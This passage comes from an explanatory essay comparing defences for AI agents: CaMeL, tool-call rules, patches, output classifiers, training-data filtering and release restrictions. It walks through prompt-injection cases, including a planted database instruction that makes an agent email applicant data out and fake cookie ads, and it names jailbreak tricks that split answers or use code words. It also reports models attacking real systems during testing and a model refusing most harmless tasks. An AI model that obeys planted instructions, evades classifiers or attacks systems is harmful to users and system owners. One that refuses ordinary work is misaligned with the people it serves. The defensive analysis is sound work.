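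The choice of model probably explains part of the gap between 77% and 30%. The planning model has to write a program that handles data it will never see, which is hard for a weak model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss seems to be shrinking as models improve, but 13 points is still a lot for a company to accept when its customers have not yet suffered an attack.

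### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Many newer systems have a coordinating agent that passes parts of a job to specialist agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an attack can get through such a system even if CaMeL protects each agent separately.

In their example, a user asks a system of AI agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handle this text as data, so their plans do not change. But the coordinating agent then includes the summary in its message to a notification agent, which treats the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the data to the attacker.

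The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across the five models, with 949 attacked tasks each, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time against undefended agents, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

A call from one agent to another is a new access route. It broke a guarantee that did not depend on recognising attacks, as opening SS7 to more firms did in telephone signalling. In practice, the old protection still stopped nearly all the attacks on the new route. These attacks were ready-made, so an attacker who targeted the weakness directly might do better. GPT-5.5 resisted all the ready-made attacks without any defence.

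Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because they normally look at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a plan in advance, with branches for everything the screen might show, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. An average plan needed 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for a plan on AgentDojo. Given five attempts at each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 57% of the tasks it could do without this protection, but it completed 28% on the first attempt.

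The attacker still cannot add a step to such a plan, but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues hid a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. Comparing the screen with the page's code caught only some of these advertisements, and asking a second model to check did not reliably help either.

Even the interpreter's labels can leak information. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret only if the program actually changes it. Suppose a variable starts as "rich" and the program changes it to "not rich" when the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays unlabelled even though it reveals that the balance is high. Their own system closes this gap, with computer-checked proofs, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. It completed about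 as many tasks as CaMeL did with its rule checks off. However, a proof that software enforces its rules does not show that the rules are the right ones.

### The objection from the NCSC

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argued that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, and parameterised queries rely on this difference. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but neither method firmly separates the data from instructions.

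David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its permissions for somebody who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but they should assume that a language model will always be confusable and limit the damage it can do, using safeguards that do not rely on the model. One simple rule is that a model reading somebody's text should have no more permissions than that person. If the remaining risk is too great, the job may not suit a language model.

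This argument is largely compatible with CaMeL, and the post recommends the CaMeL paper as an early example of protection through design. CaMeL enforces the boundary between instructions and data in its interpreter, which is ordinary software. It does not make a model distinguish the two, and the model that reads the meeting notes can still be misled by a false statement in them. David C is therefore right about the model, but the comparison with SQL injection still works for the system around it.

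A strict boundary limits an AI agent more than it limits a shop's website. The website never needs a customer's name to decide which command to run, but an agent's next step often depends on what it has just read, as when a user asks it to do whatever the latest email from the accountant requests. Foerster and colleagues identify such tasks as a basic limit of this kind of design.

The post's claim that SQL injection is now rare on websites may also be too optimistic, since the flaw remains near the top of MITRE's list.

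### Rules at the tool call

A less drastic method checks each tool call before it happens, without changing how the agent plans. In *Progent* (2025), each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the details of the call. A rule might allow payments of up to £500 only to people on a list. According to Singh and Srinivasa, Progent cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

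Stricter rules block more legitimate use. In a small test reported in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a list of approved payees reduced the completion of harmless banking tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to somebody new. The two models tested had already resisted every attack without the list, so adding it only made them less useful. However, although Fable 5 resisted the attacks without the list, it completed none of the users' tasks during them.

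A rule can also check the wrong thing. Singh and Srinivasa had an agent upload a status report to an approved service. Cutting off the network stopped the attacks but also the uploads, so they added a program that delivered requests to approved addresses. An attacker could then make the agent send a secret to the approved address, and the program would deliver it because the address was approved.

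They also tried checking the contents. A filter that looked for whole lines from the secret file missed attacks that sent only the secret value. Allowing only an exact, agreed report blocked both test attacks but also rejected harmless reports with different formatting. Ignoring formatting differences fixed this and still blocked the attacks, although that final test had only four runs.

These rules are code, which a model cannot talk its way around. Developers can instead write a policy in plain language and include it in the model's instructions. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, compared the two in August 2026. An AI model read records of successful attacks and revised the coded rules, the written policy or both, over several rounds. The researchers then attacked the agent with tasks that had played no part in the revisions. The table shows how often attacks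 succeeded:

| Attack | No added defence | Coded rules | Written policy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 66.3% | 53.0% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Instructions in material the agent reads | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| False entries in the agent's memory | 63.9% | 30.8% | 32.7% | 13.9% |
| Tampered add-on | 60.5% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Request the attacker keeps rewriting | 36.1% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
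| Harmful request spread over several turns | 30.9% | 26.5% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

Ruan and colleagues also give slightly different figures for the combined defence on the first four attacks, but these do not change the ranking.

The written policy did better than the coded rules against every attack except false memories, probably because the coded rules were a list of forbidden calls and looked only for actions resembling those in earlier attacks. The results are therefore good evidence that code is weak when it has to recognise an attack, but they provide little evidence about rules that refuse by default, such as a payee list that blocks payments to anyone not on it.

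The written policy's advantage shrank when the attacker kept rewriting the request. When the attacker instead hid instructions in material the agent read, the policy also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent finished from 24.2% to 6.7%, so much of its protection there may have come from the agent stopping work.

### Patching the condition behind an attack

Developers can also try to defend against a whole family of attacks by finding out what those attacks need in order to work. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used an AI researcher to do this for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, running on three different models. Before each attack, the AI researcher had to state why it expected the attack to succeed and what evidence would prove it wrong. It kept an explanation only after repeated confirmation.

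The study collected 117 explanations in eight families. One was that an agent may accept a series of edits that are each harmless alone but together remove a security check. Another was that an agent may accept somebody's claim to own a file without verifying it.

Mao and colleagues then wrote one patch for each family of attacks, aimed at the condition that made those attacks possible. For example, a patch might check authorisation before a privileged action, or the combined effect of several edits. When they replayed the attacks from the seven families in one test set, success rates fell by an average of 36 percentage points.

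After patching, the success rates of two attack families were still on average 33 points above those of the other five. One was fictional reframing, which presents a harmful task as part of a story. The other was spoofed trust signals, which make something look approved when it is not. A plausible reason is that a system can look up whether a user has permission, but has no record that would show whether a story is meant only as fiction.

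Together, the patches cut the attack success rate from about 76% to 35%. With Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, the rate was about 14 percentage points higher. Targeting causes evidently helped, but about a third of the attacks still worked even though the attackers had not adapted to the patches. The large savings in the coverage model came from repairs that stopped every member of a family, which these patches mostly failed to do.

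### Checking every answer

An output classifier checks what a model has written before the user receives it. Every answer goes through the same check, whether the request was typed in English or Zulu or sent as a photograph. This makes the output a natural place to block harmful answers when the model runs on the developer's own computers.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested input and output classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, mainly about chemical weapons, and had a model generate training examples from it. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

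Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system in a challenge with eight levels. Of the 339 people who took part in February 2025, four got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Two kinds of attack were hard to catch by looking at answers alone. In one, the attacker has the model split a harmful answer into harmless-looking pieces, scattered for instance through a long computer program, and then reassembles them. In the other, the attacker has the model replace dangerous terms with innocent code words. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that addresses both by checking each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A check that needs little computation covers all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. This version refused 0.05% of ordinary requests, so a broad safeguard does not have to annoy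 many people.

That figure covers ordinary traffic, and refusals can be much more common in unusual settings. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in their version of AgentDojo, apparently in at least some of their set-ups. They suspect that it refused because the test environment resembled an attack. The refusals were the model's and not necessarily a classifier's, but they would inconvenience a customer just as much.

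An output classifier still has to recognise harm, so it misses subjects that nobody put on its list. It offers little protection against an agent that does damage through a series of individually ordinary actions. Downloaded models can also run without a classifier, as did the models in the hacking tests that went wrong in 2026.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. A model cannot easily output what it never learned, so this safeguard should work on every access route, including downloaded weights.

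O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the subject and about as well on unrelated questions. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

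By contrast, ten examples could undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, because refusal training had left the harmful ability in place. With filtered training data, an attacker had to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A search tool could supply the same information, so adding one would reopen a route that filtering had closed. Operators would need a separate safeguard on what the tool can find.

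Filtering also depends on separating harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic removed material about weapons of mass destruction from a model's training data, which reduced its score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing would score 25%). This removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, without clear harm to its other abilities. Hacking would be harder to filter out, because a model uses largely the same skills to find and exploit a flaw as to repair one. The developer also has to choose what to exclude before training, and changing that choice later is expensive.

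### Restricting a model before its release

When Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public, citing a large increase in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

Anthropic applied refusal by default to the whole of its Mythos model. It did not need a classifier to recognise criminals' requests, because criminals had no account, but most legitimate users had no account either. Epoch AI, a research organisation, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic's caution therefore had some basis, but it could only help until other developers caught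 up.

In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. It launched with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. False alarms do less harm this way, because an innocent user gets an answer from the weaker model instead of a refusal.

Safeguards prepared in advance still needed repair, and Anthropic soon had to update a classifier to block the jailbreak that Amazon researchers found. But because of the preparation, the public route opened with some protection against a harm that Anthropic had predicted, and defenders had about two months to work on their software first.

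Restricting who can use a model does not control what the model does for those who have access. Mythos 5, a later model, attacked real systems while an approved contractor was testing it.

### Defending the target instead of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put much less weight on most of these safeguards. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argued that whether an answer is harmful usually depends on information the model doesn't have. The same persuasive email asking somebody to open a link may be marketing or phishing, depending on the website behind the link and the sender's intention.

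A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest marketers, and a criminal could still describe the email as marketing or use another model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore concluded that the main defences against misuse belong downstream, where an attack reaches its target. Email filters and warnings about dangerous websites cover more access routes than any safeguard on a single model, because they work whether a person, a commercial chatbot or a downloaded model wrote the message.

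The hacking incidents of 2026 support the argument that safety depends on more than the model, because OpenAI's models attacked outside systems far less often when they ran with the instructions and software from the company's public products.

However, if an AI company relies on banks and email providers to stop fraud, the costs fall on others, and the company has little financial reason to make fraud harder. British banks once had similarly little reason to secure their cash machines.

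A more serious reply is that some harms are hard to stop once a model has given its answer. A spam filter can be improved over billions of messages, and each failure is usually small, but a new pathogen might spread before anyone had identified it. Some barriers would still stand between a model's answer and an outbreak. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request. But those barriers are few, and vaccines come after people have started to fall ill. If an attack could kill thousands on the first attempt, even a classifier that misses some requests or an incomplete filter on training data may be worth using despite its drawbacks.

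Hacking falls somewhere between phishing and pathogens. The people who run a vulnerable system can repair it, and AI can help them find the flaw, but an attacker may need only one computer that nobody has updated. Project Glasswing restricted the model so that downstream defenders would have a head start. How much this helped depends on how many of them installed the repairs before comparable models became available to attackers.
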